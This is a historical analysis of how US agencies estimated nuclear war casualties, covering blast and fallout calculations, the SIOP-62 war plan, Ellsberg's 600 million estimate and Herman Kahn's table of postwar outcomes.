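# Casualty estimates in nuclear war planning and the normalization of catastrophic outcomes

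## How a nuclear casualty estimate is made

A nuclear casualty estimate is a calculation of how many people a particular nuclear attack would kill or injure. US government agencies began making such estimates in the late 1940s, when they projected millions of deaths from atomic bombs. By the mid-1950s, the hydrogen bomb had raised the figures to scores of millions. The historian William Burr (2023) traces the use of these estimates in war plans, decisions about how many weapons to buy, comparisons of American and Soviet strength, and arms control.

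People disagree about whether such figures made mass death easier to accept. Some argue that the figures helped normalize it, turning an outcome once treated as intolerable into an ordinary input to decisions. Others argue that the figures frightened the leaders who read them. The dispute has recently extended to artificial intelligence, where researchers and executives estimate p(doom), the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some critics suspect that these estimates also make catastrophe easier to accept.

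Casualties include both deaths and injuries, while fatalities are deaths only. Sources often confuse the two terms, and in a large attack the difference runs to millions of people.

### What kills people

*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) is the fullest public account of the physics written during the Cold War. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised Congress, wrote it for the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. The report's standard weapon has a yield of one megaton, the energy of a million tons of TNT.

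Most of the damage to a city comes from blast. Analysts measure blast as overpressure, the air pressure above normal, in pounds per square inch (psi). The human body can withstand about 30 psi, but a house collapses at about 5, and the winds that accompany 2 or 3 psi can blow people out of a modern office building. Most blast deaths therefore come from collapsing buildings and flying objects, and the number of deaths varies from one building to the next.

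About 35 percent of a nuclear explosion's energy is released as heat and light, which arrive seconds before the blast wave. A one-megaton explosion can cause third-degree burns up to 8 kilometres away. The number of people burned depends on how many are in direct view of the fireball, which is fewer than 1 percent on a winter night and perhaps more than 25 percent on a clear summer weekend afternoon. For a one-megaton explosion on Detroit, OTA calculated between 1,000 and 190,000 burn deaths among people not killed by the blast. Heat and blast also start fires, which war planners generally left out of their damage calculations because weather and construction make fire hard to predict.

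The explosion also emits a burst of prompt radiation. A dose of 300 rem (a unit of biological damage) received within a few days kills about 10 percent of those exposed, 450 rem about half, and 600 rem about 90 percent. Prompt radiation from a large weapon adds few deaths to the count, because the blast kills most people close enough to receive a lethal dose. But with a one-kiloton weapon, lethal radiation reaches farther than the 5-psi ring.

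Fallout is radioactive debris that returns to the ground after a nuclear explosion. It is heaviest when the fireball touches the surface and draws up soil, as it would in an attack on buried missile silos. Who is exposed depends on the wind. In OTA's Detroit case, a southwest wind carried the plume over sparsely populated Canadian farmland, while a northwest wind carried it over Cleveland and Pittsburgh. The radiation weakens tenfold in the first 7 hours and a hundredfold in 49, so a few days in shelter can save lives.

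Other deaths come later, from untreated injuries, disease, hunger and cold, and from an economy that can no longer supply the survivors. OTA thought that a large attack would probably kill millions more people, perhaps tens of millions, in the months or years after the first weeks. It knew of no way to estimate the chance that industrial civilization would collapse. Soot from burning cities could also cool and darken the Earth's surface, an effect called nuclear winter that scientists first calculated in the 1980s.

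### The steps of the calculation

The analyst first specifies the targets, the number and yield of the weapons, and the height at which each one bursts. A surface burst suits a missile silo because it produces the highest pressure close to the explosion, while an air burst suits a city because it spreads lower pressure over a wider area. In the Office of Technology Assessment's calculations for a one-megaton attack on Detroit, raising the burst from the surface to 6,000 feet nearly doubled the estimated fatalities.

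The assumed size of an attack and the choice of targets can largely determine a casualty estimate. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret staff that gamed nuclear wars for the president, assumed in its 1956 study that a Soviet surprise attack would land 4,407 megatons on the United States. Two years later it assumed 2,186, according to the State Department's *Paper Prepared by the NSC Staff*. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) estimated that a Soviet first strike without warning would kill 75 million Americans if it hit military and urban-industrial targets, and 56 million if it hit only military targets.

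The analyst then draws rings of equal overpressure, or contours of equal radiation dose, around each burst and counts the people inside each zone, usually from census data that place everyone at home. The analyst multiplies the number of people in each zone by an assumed death rate for that zone and adds the results to get the total deaths. To avoid counting anyone twice, analysts normally consider only the effect most likely to kill at each distance, so the estimate leaves out people who would survive either a burn or a radiation dose alone but die from both together.

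The last step is to choose a cut-off date for counting deaths, which can change the total more than the choice of weapons. In the 1958 net evaluation, the estimated death toll from an American retaliatory attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies was 71 million immediately and 196 million by the thirtieth day, out of a population of 952 million (National Security Archive, *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs*, 2014).

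Military planners and civil defence officials also use the same calculations for different purposes. Planners need to know what an attack will destroy even if the weather is bad and weapons fail, so they leave out any effects they cannot count on. OTA warned that actual damage would probably exceed such figures. According to Burr, the officials who prepared a 1969 study for arms control talks acknowledged at the time that their fatality figures, which were based on blast alone, were too low.

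### One megaton on a uniform city

Suppose a one-megaton weapon explodes on the ground at the centre of a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, the density OTA assumed for Leningrad (now St Petersburg) because it had no better data. The rings and death rates below come from OTA's hypothetical surface burst on Detroit, with the areas rounded.

| Overpressure | Distance (km) | Area (sq km) | People | Death rate | Deaths |
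|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 12 psi | 0–2.7 | 24 | 240,000 | 100% | 240,000 |
| 5–12 psi | 2.7–4.4 | 36 | 360,000 | 50% | 180,000 |
| 2–5 psi | 4.4–7.6 | 120 | 1,200,000 | 5% | 60,000 |
| 1–2 psi | 7.6–11.9 | 266 | 2,660,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | | 446 | 4,460,000 | | 480,000 |

The Detroit case also implies injury rates of about 40, 45 and 25 percent in the three outer rings. Those rates give 1.35 million injured in this city. The same nighttime attack therefore causes 480,000 fatalities and 1.83 million casualties, which include both the dead and the injured.

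Estimated deaths are proportional to population density, but they also depend on where people live within the rings. OTA placed 1.32 million people in the Detroit rings and estimated that 220,000 of them would die. If the same population were spread evenly over the same area, the estimate would fall to about 140,000, because fewer people would live in the second ring, where half the residents would die. OTA's estimate rose by 130,000 for an attack during working hours, when the downtown offices would be full.

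Assumptions about shelter change the total further. Many analysts simplified the calculation by choosing one lethal overpressure and counting everyone inside that ring as dead, assuming that survivors inside would roughly equal deaths outside. At 5 psi, this method gives 600,000 deaths in the uniform city. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Urban Blast Fatality Calculations* (Schmidt, 1971), a study for the Office of Civil Defense, used 4 psi for people without shelter and 12 psi for people in shelters below ground. For the same bomb and city, interpolating between the published rings gives about 780,000 deaths at 4 psi and 240,000 at 12 psi, about a threefold difference.

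Sending people to shelters would not necessarily have saved them. Schmidt found that using the shelter spaces in the government's national survey might substantially increase blast deaths, even though he assumed that the weakest of those shelters was stronger than a house. The most likely reason is that moving to the shelters brought people closer to where the weapons would fall.

For fallout, the analyst uses radiation dose instead of blast pressure. A shelter's protection factor is the dose outside divided by the dose inside. Someone who receives 900 rem in the open during the first week will almost certainly die. A protection factor of 3 cuts the dose to 300 rem and the risk of death to about 10 percent. A factor of 10 cuts the dose to 90 rem, which is enough to cause nausea but not fatal illness.

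### From one city to a country

National estimates need a quicker method than drawing rings for thousands of weapons. Schmidt tested one that Robert Galiano and the physicist Hugh Everett had derived in 1967, the "square root damage law". It treats a city's population as a bell curve, densest at the centre, and assumes that the attacker places weapons so as to kill as many people as possible. The fraction that survives is

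S = (1 + √X) × e^(−√X), where X = W × p × R² / σ².

W is the number of weapons, p the chance that each arrives and explodes, R the radius at which the blast is lethal and σ the spread of the population around the centre. When X is 1, about 26 percent of the city dies. Quadrupling the number of weapons raises the share to 59 percent, and quadrupling it again raises the share to 91 percent. Each added weapon kills fewer people than the one before, which mattered greatly once officials began to ask how many weapons were enough.

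The curve closely matched Schmidt's computer runs for Detroit, Washington and Flint, but its inputs were uncertain. Reasonable changes in yield, accuracy, reliability or the assumed strength of buildings could alter the number of weapons needed for a given death toll by more than 20 percent. The totals were also expected values, or averages of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. Even if the analyst knew every input exactly, misses and duds alone could make the result of a single attack very different from that average. Schmidt concluded that it was difficult, if not impossible, to find a nationwide fatality calculation that was not likely to contain large errors. He had left out fire, fallout and injuries, as most strategic studies did.

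### Who made the official figures

Several bodies did this work for different purposes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, advised the president and approved the nuclear war plan. From 1960 the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff wrote that plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), at Strategic Air Command headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska. Its planners matched weapons to targets and measured success mainly by blast damage. The civilian staff of the Office of the Secretary of Defense used fatality figures to judge which forces were worth buying.

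The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, established in 1955, reported to the president through the National Security Council. It estimated the "net" result of a war, meaning both sides' losses of people, industry and military forces. In his directive for 1963, quoted in the subcommittee's *Oral Presentation* (1963), the president asked it to evaluate a series of hypothetical wars, one for each year, with emphasis on the damage to the United States. By early 1965 the subcommittee no longer existed, and the White House had lost a source of estimates outside the Pentagon's control. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had argued that the Joint Chiefs and his own department now did the work better. The National Security Archive points to a further motive, his anger at a report on the defence of Western Europe.

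Almost none of this was public. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee prepared its 1958 report in three numbered copies, and historians did not learn of its work until the 1980s and 1990s. *Long-Classified U.S. Estimates of Nuclear War Casualties During the Cold War* (National Security Archive, 2022) attributes the long secrecy to the scale of the projected deaths. A more ordinary reason was that the same documents described targets, weapons and American weaknesses. Outsiders therefore had little means of checking the calculations. Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel built their own model at Princeton and, in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (1986), described it as the first such capability outside the mostly classified government domain.

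An estimate therefore means little unless readers know who asked for it, what it counted, what it left out and what decisions it was used to make. For the 1958 evaluation, President Eisenhower had told the staff to assume an attack on both military targets and cities, which came to include every city of more than 25,000 people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The staff counted the dead in those countries at the moment of attack and again after 30 days, so the total of 196 million excluded later deaths from hunger and disease.

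Gerard Smith, a senior State Department official, responded with questions about morality and excessive destruction. Eisenhower thought the level of destruction was about right but did not want it to grow, and he asked which kind of retaliation would best deter the Soviet Union. The resulting study, delivered in October 1959, proposed an "optimum mix" of military and urban-industrial targets, with a 90 percent probability of achieving the required damage to each. Casualties would exceed 35 percent of the Soviet population and 15 percent of the Chinese. The first SIOP followed from that study.

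## The 1961 Joint Chiefs estimate of 600 million deaths

SIOP-62, the first version of the plan, took effect on 1 April 1961. That spring, as Daniel Ellsberg recalled in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009), the Joint Chiefs told the White House that their plans for general war would kill roughly 600 million people. No one has found the document. The closest surviving one, from June 1961, contains a total just over a third as large.

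### Ellsberg's account

Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded mainly by the Air Force. In 1961 he was on loan to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, drafting new guidance for nuclear war plans. He wrote a question asking how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if the United States carried out its plans for general war. Robert Komer, a member of the White House national security staff, sent it to the Joint Chiefs in President Kennedy's name.

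Ellsberg expected the question to embarrass the Joint Chiefs. Air Force planners he worked with were convinced that nobody had ever calculated the plans' total human consequences, and admitting this would have helped the civilians who wanted to change the plans. He asked only about the Soviet Union and China so that the military staff could not ask for more time to estimate deaths in other countries, such as Albania.

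The Joint Chiefs answered in about a week with a graph on a single sheet of paper. A straight line rose from 275 million deaths in the first hours to 325 million after six months, as more people died from injuries and fallout. The six-month cut-off was arbitrary.

Ellsberg then drafted a second question, about deaths in all other countries the American attack would affect. The Joint Chiefs replied with a table showing about 100 million additional deaths in Eastern Europe, perhaps another 100 million from fallout in Western Europe, and at least 100 million from fallout in mostly neutral countries near the Soviet bloc or China, including Finland, Austria, Afghanistan, India and Japan. Together with the 325 million on the graph, these make 625 million, which Ellsberg rounded to 600 million. The deaths in Western Europe depended on the wind, so in another season the total might have been nearer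 525 million.

Neither answer included the injured, because Ellsberg had not asked about them. They also left out the people Soviet retaliation would kill in the United States and Europe.

Ellsberg concluded that the Joint Chiefs were not embarrassed by the question or their answer, mainly because they replied promptly and without apology. But officers who owed the president an answer would probably have replied promptly whatever they felt, so the quick reply is weak evidence of their attitude to the deaths. It does suggest that Ellsberg's contacts among the planners were wrong, and that someone had already made the calculation or could make it quickly.

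### What the surviving documents support

Burr thinks the graph may be among Pentagon records from the early 1960s that the National Archives has not yet processed. Until someone finds it, the claim rests on Ellsberg's memory of papers he saw decades before he wrote about them. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* first gave the Joint Chiefs' estimate as 275 million deaths in Burr's 2023 article, then corrected it to roughly 600 million. Both numbers come from Ellsberg, the first as the starting point of his graph and the second as his worldwide total. The correction cited his 2017 book, *The Doomsday Machine*, not a newly discovered document.

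Separate evidence supports part of the total. In 1981 the Navy briefly opened the papers of Admiral Arleigh Burke, its chief when SIOP-62 was written, and Fred Kaplan, a doctoral student, took notes on them before the Navy closed them again. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) reports the figures Kaplan published in 1983, which estimate that an attack by the full force would kill 285 million Russians and Chinese and injure 40 million more. The deaths alone fall within the range on Ellsberg's graph. Deaths and injuries together come to 325 million, exactly the top of that range, so Ellsberg may have remembered a total for casualties as a total for deaths. The match could also be a coincidence, since he remembered a line that rose over six months.

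The June document is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Berlin Contingency Planning* (1961). The Soviet Union was then threatening Western access to West Berlin, and Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state advising Kennedy, had asked what a nuclear war would do to each side's civil society. The Joint Chiefs estimated that the full force would cause casualties among 54 percent of the Soviet population and 16 percent of the Chinese. For the alert force, the part kept ready for immediate launch, they estimated 37 percent and 10 percent.

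On Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, Burr converted the full-force percentages into 108 million Soviet and 104 million Chinese deaths. The Soviet figure appears to be an arithmetic error. He assumed a Soviet population of 217 million, and 54 percent of that is 117 million, which is the figure used in the table below. The Joint Chiefs wrote "casualties", but Burr took this to mean deaths, as did the White House aide Carl Kaysen in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961).

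| Area | Ellsberg's account (deaths) | Berlin paper (casualties) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and China | 325 million | 221 million | 104 million |
| Eastern Europe | 100 million | 4 million | 96 million |
| Western Europe | up to 100 million | no estimate | 100 million |
| Neutral neighbours | at least 100 million | no estimate | 100 million |
| Total | about 625 million | 225 million | 400 million |

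Half of the 400 million difference arises because the Berlin paper contains no estimate of the deaths that American fallout would cause in allied and neutral countries. The cut-off date can explain about 50 million more, because the Joint Chiefs counted the effects of fallout for only 72 hours in the Berlin paper, while the deaths on Ellsberg's graph rose by 50 million between the first hours and the sixth month. About 150 million deaths remain unexplained, or more if the Berlin figures include the injured.

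Some 54 million of these are in the Soviet Union and China. Ellsberg's graph began at 275 million deaths within hours, already more than the 221 million casualties in the Berlin paper after three days. A longer counting period therefore cannot explain the difference, but other assumptions might. For the Berlin figures, the Joint Chiefs assumed that at least one weapon would reach each aim point and that people had 60 percent shielding from fallout. They warned that the results would vary with the number of weapons that arrived. Ellsberg does not say what the graph assumed about weapon arrivals or shielding.

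The other 96 million are in Eastern Europe, where the two sources are hardest to reconcile. The Joint Chiefs described 4 million casualties as about 4 percent of the population of the six Soviet satellite countries, so 100 million deaths would mean almost everyone there. SIOP-62 called for attacks only on military targets in those countries, mainly airfields. According to Kaysen's annex, the 4 million included only casualties from strikes by forces committed to the SIOP. Regional commanders had other nuclear weapons that could have killed many more people, but neither Kaysen nor the Joint Chiefs estimated how many.

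The deaths that Ellsberg reported in allied and neutral countries are also hard to reconcile with the planners' own limits on the radiation that friendly populations could receive. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) records that the planners stayed within these limits by switching many weapons from ground bursts to air bursts. Their check counted only one weapon at each aim point and ignored every weapon outside the SIOP, so actual doses could have been far above the limits. Even so, 200 million deaths among allies and neutrals would mean that the limits had failed almost completely.

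There is fairly good evidence that officials expected the plan to kill more than 200 million people in the Soviet Union and China, and Kaplan's notes support a figure close to 300 million. Ellsberg is the only witness to the total of 600 million.

### How SIOP-62 produced such totals

In August 1960 the Joint Chiefs gave the SIOP-62 planners damage criteria, the levels of destruction that the plan had to achieve. The declassified guidance did not set a number of people to kill, and the deaths followed from the criteria. Censors have removed the figures for these criteria from the released text, but Burr infers that the required probability was 90 percent, as in the 1959 study, for severe damage to nuclear forces, moderate damage to military and government control centres, and the destruction of half the industrial floor space in the cities attacked.

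A single weapon could rarely meet them. Kaysen found that the average weapon in the plan had a 56.8 percent chance of reaching its target and exploding, so planners assigned several weapons to the same aim point. If each of n weapons has an independent chance p of arriving, the chance that at least one arrives is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 0.568, one weapon gives a 57 percent chance, two give 81 percent, three give 92 percent and four give almost 97 percent. Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, told McNamara that lowering the required probability from 90 to 70 percent would halve the number of weapons needed, while raising it to 99 percent would double it. York's figures match the formula. Cutting the chance of failure from 10 percent to 1 percent means squaring it, which takes twice as many weapons.

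Weapons added as insurance would still explode if they arrived, and on average more than two of every four aimed at one point would arrive. Kaysen counted 3,423 weapons for 1,077 aim points in the full force. The planners did not count damage from weapons that missed, although Burke warned that misses "will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". Army and Navy commanders argued that the planners could use fewer weapons if they counted fire and radiation as well as blast.

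When McNamara visited the planners in February 1961, he asked how many weapons their criteria would assign to a city like Nagasaki. The answer was three 80-kiloton weapons, with a combined yield about 11 times that of the 22-kiloton bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945. McNamara thought several weapons arriving at the same place could cause "fantastic" levels of fallout.

The plan also gave the president little choice. Kaysen explained that its 16 options differed only in how many bombers and missiles would have time to get ready. Every option drew on the same list of targets, whether the United States struck first or retaliated, and the plan kept no forces in reserve. Longer warning allowed the United States to attack more of the targets with more weapons. The alert force would strike 199 Soviet and 49 Chinese cities, and the full force 295 and 78.

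The plan called for attacking China even if China was not in the war. During the Pentagon's first review of the plan, General David Shoup, head of the Marine Corps, saw a chart showing that the initial attack would kill tens of millions of Chinese. According to Kaplan, Shoup asked whether the United States could leave China out if it was not fighting. General Thomas Power, who led both Strategic Air Command and the planning staff, replied that he hoped nobody would think of it, because it would "really screw up the plan". Shoup said that a plan to kill millions of Chinese in a war that was not theirs was "not the American way".

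Shoup repeated his objection in writing in February 1961, on the narrower ground that the plan did not follow national policy, which allowed attacks on China only "as necessary". He conceded that the procedures included some way to withhold strikes but considered it inadequate. The Joint Chiefs said the president could already exempt particular countries and recall bombers after launch. But the planning staff discouraged exemptions because they had designed the plan "for execution as a whole".

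Shoup had less at stake than the other service chiefs because the Marine Corps had the smallest nuclear role. The Army and Navy also objected to the level of destruction, but they did so while resisting Strategic Air Command's control of nuclear planning, so it is hard to separate their concern about deaths from their own interests. Eisenhower had no such rivalry. After his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, reported on SIOP-62 in November 1960, Eisenhower told an aide that the number of targets and the excess of weapons "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but his administration approved the plan the following month.

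### Winning with 50 million dead

The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's studies show how officials could see such numbers and still describe one side as having the advantage. The 1958 study estimated that 196 million people in the Communist bloc would be dead after 30 days. The Soviet surprise attack would kill 50 million of the 179 million Americans and leave another 9 million sick or injured. The staff still concluded that the "balance of strength" would favour the United States.

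According to the National Security Archive, this balance compared nuclear forces and industrial capacity, not deaths. The United States had lost 28 percent of its people and the bloc as a whole 21 percent, so a comparison by share of population would have favored the bloc instead, although the bloc's figure included China's much larger population.

The Joint Chiefs reached a similar conclusion in the Berlin paper with even less information. They told Acheson that a nuclear exchange would cause many millions of American casualties but that the United States "ultimately would prevail" and the Soviet Union would not. In the same answer they acknowledged having no recent, generally accepted study of American losses. The latest one they thought useful was the subcommittee's 1959 evaluation, and they did not have access to its results.

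Kaysen criticized this way of thinking. He wrote that military planners would somehow count it as an American victory if the United States lost 30 percent of its people and 20 percent of its industry while the Communist bloc lost twice those shares.

Kennedy heard his first briefing from the subcommittee on 20 July 1961. In its scenario, a Soviet surprise attack in late 1963 would kill between 48 and 71 million Americans outright. After a month, the American response would have killed 67 million people in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China. These death tolls were far lower than those on Ellsberg's graph, probably in part because the United States would be retaliating with only the forces that survived the Soviet attack. The staff added that the destruction would be "so vast as to practically defy accurate assessment".

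Secretary of State Dean Rusk later recalled that Kennedy turned to him after a briefing of this kind and said, "And we call ourselves the human race." The National Security Archive thinks this was probably the occasion but cannot be certain. In January 1962 Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs what the plan would do to Poland, where they expected 2.6 million casualties. Ellsberg mainly objected that Kennedy, whatever he felt, left the forces and the plan in place.

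The subcommittee's judgement changed as Soviet forces grew. In its 1962 study, it still found that the net result would favour the United States. A year later, it found that neither country could avoid very severe damage and high casualties in a full nuclear exchange, even if the United States struck first. Kennedy concluded that the two sides had reached a "nuclear stalemate".

### Kaysen's smaller attack

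Kaysen was a Harvard economist working for McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser. On 5 September 1961 he sent a memorandum to General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative. The United States planned to send ground troops towards Berlin if the Soviet Union closed the roads, and Kaysen asked what would happen if Soviet forces drove them back. Under SIOP-62 the next step was to kill as much as 54 percent of the Soviet population. Kaysen doubted the president would be ready to order this, and thought the 72-hour cut-off made the 54 percent figure too low.

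He wanted a plan for a smaller first strike, and an annex to the memorandum sketched one. It had 88 aim points, all bomber bases or missile sites, compared with more than a thousand in the SIOP. About 41 bombers would need to reach their targets, so 55 would set out, flying low to avoid radar. They would explode their weapons in the air to reduce fallout. The annex estimated that the first raid would kill fewer than a million people in the Soviet Union, and probably not many more than 500,000. The United States would hold back most of its weapons and threaten Soviet cities with them to deter retaliation against American cities.

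Kaysen called the plan's assumptions reasonable but said that only detailed studies and exercises could test them. He did not know how many Soviet weapons would survive the raid. Another annex estimated that even a few megatons on American cities could kill 5 to 13 million people, because so many lived in New York and Chicago.

Kaysen used the casualty figures to show that SIOP-62 was too destructive to be a sensible response to a defeat on the ground. The figures also made a surprise nuclear attack that killed half a million people look moderate by comparison. He wanted an operation "more effective and less frightful" than the SIOP, and a president might have found such an operation easier to order. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy knew about the first-strike proposal but was more interested in finding ways to prevent any use of nuclear weapons.

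The Joint Chiefs continued to defend the existing plan. Their briefing prepared for Kennedy, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)*, dated 13 September 1961, presented it as the "optimum employment" of American nuclear forces in an initial attack. Power had already told them that the SIOP-62 guidance was also good enough for the next plan.

### What SIOP-63 changed

The planners received new guidance at the end of October 1961, and SIOP-63 replaced the first plan in summer 1962. Strategic Air Command's history describes three tasks, which the president could combine through five attack options. The first was to destroy Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces while sparing the highest military command centres and making every effort to limit damage to people and industry. The United States could also withhold attacks on China or any of the satellite countries, as Shoup had wanted.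 The guidance called for the United States to keep enough nuclear strength under control to retain its superiority throughout the war.

The president could therefore formally choose between attacking weapons alone and attacking cities as well. The attacks remained very large, and one insider later described the new options as "five choices for massive retaliation". Before the new guidance arrived, representatives of the Atlantic and Pacific commands on the planning staff had complained that planners were preparing SIOP-62's successor with almost the same methods. They had asked for a smaller target list, a reserve force and a full count of each weapon's effects. Burr judges that the basic structure of the options did not change until the late 1970s.

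## Herman Kahn's scale of postwar outcomes

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, studied how many Americans a nuclear war might kill, whereas the Joint Chiefs' figures for SIOP-62 mostly covered deaths abroad. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he argued that a war might kill 2 million Americans or 160 million, and that the government's preparations could make much of the difference. He also claimed that most survivors would go on to live normal lives, which could be false even if he was right about the deaths.

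Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* grew out of a study of civil defence. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) looked into shelters, fallout and economic recovery because civil defence might make an attack less catastrophic and might give the United States more freedom of action in peacetime foreign policy. About 20 people worked on the study for an average of four months each, at RAND's expense. Kahn presented the results to a congressional subcommittee in June 1959, and his testimony appears in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959). He gave the Princeton lectures that became the book the same year. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, says *On Thermonuclear War* sold 30,000 copies, a large number for a long technical work.

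### The table

Kahn titled one of the book's tables "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States". It pairs seven American death tolls with the time the economy would need to recover. The tolls exclude the injured. This report adds the right-hand column below, based on a 1960 population of about 180 million.

| American deaths | Economic recovery | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 year | 1% |
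| 5 million | 2 years | 3% |
| 10 million | 5 years | 6% |
| 20 million | 10 years | 11% |
| 40 million | 20 years | 22% |
| 80 million | 50 years | 44% |
| 160 million | 100 years | 89% |

Under the figures Kahn printed a question, "Will the survivors envy the dead?", which he thought more important than either column.

Kahn's recovery times are almost certainly illustrative. They are 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 years, the round numbers people choose when they know only the rough size of something, and they work out to about one year for every 2 million dead. A real calculation of how a wrecked economy recovers would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

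In a passage from his preface that Wohlstetter quotes, Kahn gave a general defence of using numbers in this way. He wrote that people need quantitative measures to communicate even intuitive notions accurately, though the result may look more certain than it is. That danger is greatest in the recovery column, because analysts could calculate deaths from a specified attack, with large errors, but had no comparable method for recovery. Nearly twenty years later, the speed of recovery, and whether it would happen at all, still seemed "beyond calculation" to OTA.

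### The case for comparing catastrophes

Kahn's argument for telling the rows apart does not need exact recovery times. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A nuclear war could happen despite every effort to prevent it.
2. Some nuclear wars would kill many times more people than others.
3. A war that kills 20 million people is much less bad than one that kills 40 million, although both are catastrophes.
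4. Decisions made before a war, about shelters, evacuation, weapons and targets, can change how many people die in it.
5. It is therefore irresponsible for officials to treat all nuclear wars as equally bad and refuse to compare them.

In the book Kahn imagined a country whose defences would hold deaths to 40 million. If the country neglected those defences and a war then killed 80 million, it would have suffered a second disaster almost as bad as the first. If a few billion dollars cut the toll to 20 million, the money would have been well spent, though the survivors would have nothing to celebrate. Kaysen made a similar comparison in 1961 when he proposed a smaller first strike.

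It is hard to reject the third premise without saying that 20 million additional deaths do not matter. The fourth depends on what governments can do. In *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities*, Kahn (1958) proposed a programme of about $500 million, and gave Congress a breakdown. Half the money would buy radiation meters and pay for finding, marking and stocking existing buildings that could protect people from fallout. Most of the rest would go on evacuation, research and planning, because Kahn thought the government did not yet know enough to spend billions on shelters.

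Kahn estimated that inexpensive measures might save 20 to 50 million lives, at $10 to $25 per life saved. He told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the dollar figures in his budget were "quantitative expressions of intuitive judgments". He expected larger programmes of moderate civil defence, combined with reasonable military forces, to protect about half the population against a surprise attack in the 1960s with high confidence, another quarter with medium confidence and the last quarter with low confidence.

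The argument also leaves out how preparations affect the chance of war. Suppose a shelter programme would reduce deaths in a war from 40 million to 20 million. If the chance of war stays at 5 percent, expected deaths fall from 2 million to 1 million. If the programme makes leaders bolder and the chance rises to 12 percent, expected deaths increase to 2.4 million. Comparing two rows of the table is not enough to decide whether to build the shelters.

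Civil defence appealed to Kahn partly because it would affect how leaders behaved. He distinguished deterring an attack on the United States from deterring an extreme provocation elsewhere, such as an invasion of Western Europe. To deter the second, the United States would have to threaten to strike first, and the threat would be credible only if Soviet leaders believed that Americans could survive the retaliation. He therefore asked people how many deaths the country would accept rather than abandon its allies. He told the subcommittee that Europeans guessed between 2 and 20 million, and wrote in the book that most Americans answered between 10 and 60 million.

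Kahn expected the stronger threat to prevent provocations and so make war less likely. But he also said that if an evacuation of American cities failed to make the Soviet Union back down, the United States might decide that war was less risky than giving way. He could not show which effect would be larger.

In a 1960 magazine extract, Kahn called unease about having a credible ability to start, fight and end wars "close to irresponsible". This position is much stronger than the five-step argument supports. Someone could agree that 20 million deaths are better than 40 million and still reject a first-strike threat, or put the effort into arms control. Kahn himself saw reducing the damage of a war as one purpose of arms control, and he ruled out preventive war.

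### Would the survivors live normal lives?

Just after the table, Kahn made the more doubtful claim that the increase in human tragedy after a war would not preclude "normal and happy lives for the majority of survivors and their descendants". In his testimony he said that, with reasonable preparations, the economy could return to about half its prewar level within a year and recover fully in 5 to 15 years. He limited these conclusions to roughly the next 10 or 15 years. He said nobody knew whether a country could get through a war 30 years later, even if it spent hundreds of billions of dollars.

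#### Large cities and the rest of the country

The RAND team divided the United States into an "A country", made up of the 50 to 100 largest cities, and a "B country" of smaller towns and rural areas. The B country had well over 100 million people and much of the nation's wealth. Kahn argued that even if an attack completely destroyed the A country, the B country could probably survive and rebuild it in about 10 years.

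He supported this with an analogy to foreign trade. Before the First World War, many experts wrongly believed that nations could not live long without trade. But a nation cut off from trade still has its own cities, with their ports, specialist factories, hospitals and government offices, whereas the B country would have lost most of these at once. OTA pointed out that rural people would be more likely than city dwellers to survive, so the survivors would lack some key industrial skills. It also thought that even a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy under favourable circumstances, which gives Kahn some support.

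Kahn told the subcommittee of the 10-year figure, "We have no faith in that calculation." He added that nobody knew how to do it and that he could not say whether the result was optimistic or pessimistic. Quoting the figure without these caveats makes it seem much more certain than Kahn said it was.

Some of Kahn's other economic claims were about output per person, which can stay high even when many people die. If a war destroyed half the country's wealth and killed a third of its people, or 60 million, wealth per survivor would fall by only a quarter, and the survivors might be fairly well supplied.

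Kahn's best historical evidence was the Soviet Union, which by his account lost about a tenth of its people and a third of its wealth in the Second World War and had recovered by 1951. The Soviet case shows that a society can survive enormous losses, but those losses came over four years, and the government kept working throughout. A nuclear attack could do its damage in a day and destroy the government as well.

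#### Strontium-90 in food

Strontium-90 is a long-lived fission product that the body treats like calcium and stores in bone, where it can cause cancer. Kahn discussed a calculation that 10 megatons of fission products, spread evenly over American farmland, would make its food exceed the peacetime safety limit. He multiplied the amount by 10 to allow for decay and weathering, and by 10 again because fallout does not spread evenly, which raised it to 1,000 megatons. He still thought the calculation misleading, because peacetime limits probably would not apply after a war and people would take steps to reduce the danger.

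Kahn proposed sorting food into grades by contamination. "A food", the cleanest, would go to children and pregnant women. "B food" could have 10 times as much contamination and would be expensive but open to everyone. "C food" could have 100 times as much and would be cheap. He estimated that a person who lived on it would receive about 20 roentgens a year in the bones and lose less than a year of life expectancy. "D food", with up to 1,000 times as much, would be only for people over 40 or 50. They would absorb little strontium, and since bone cancer takes 20 or 30 years to develop, most would die of something else first.

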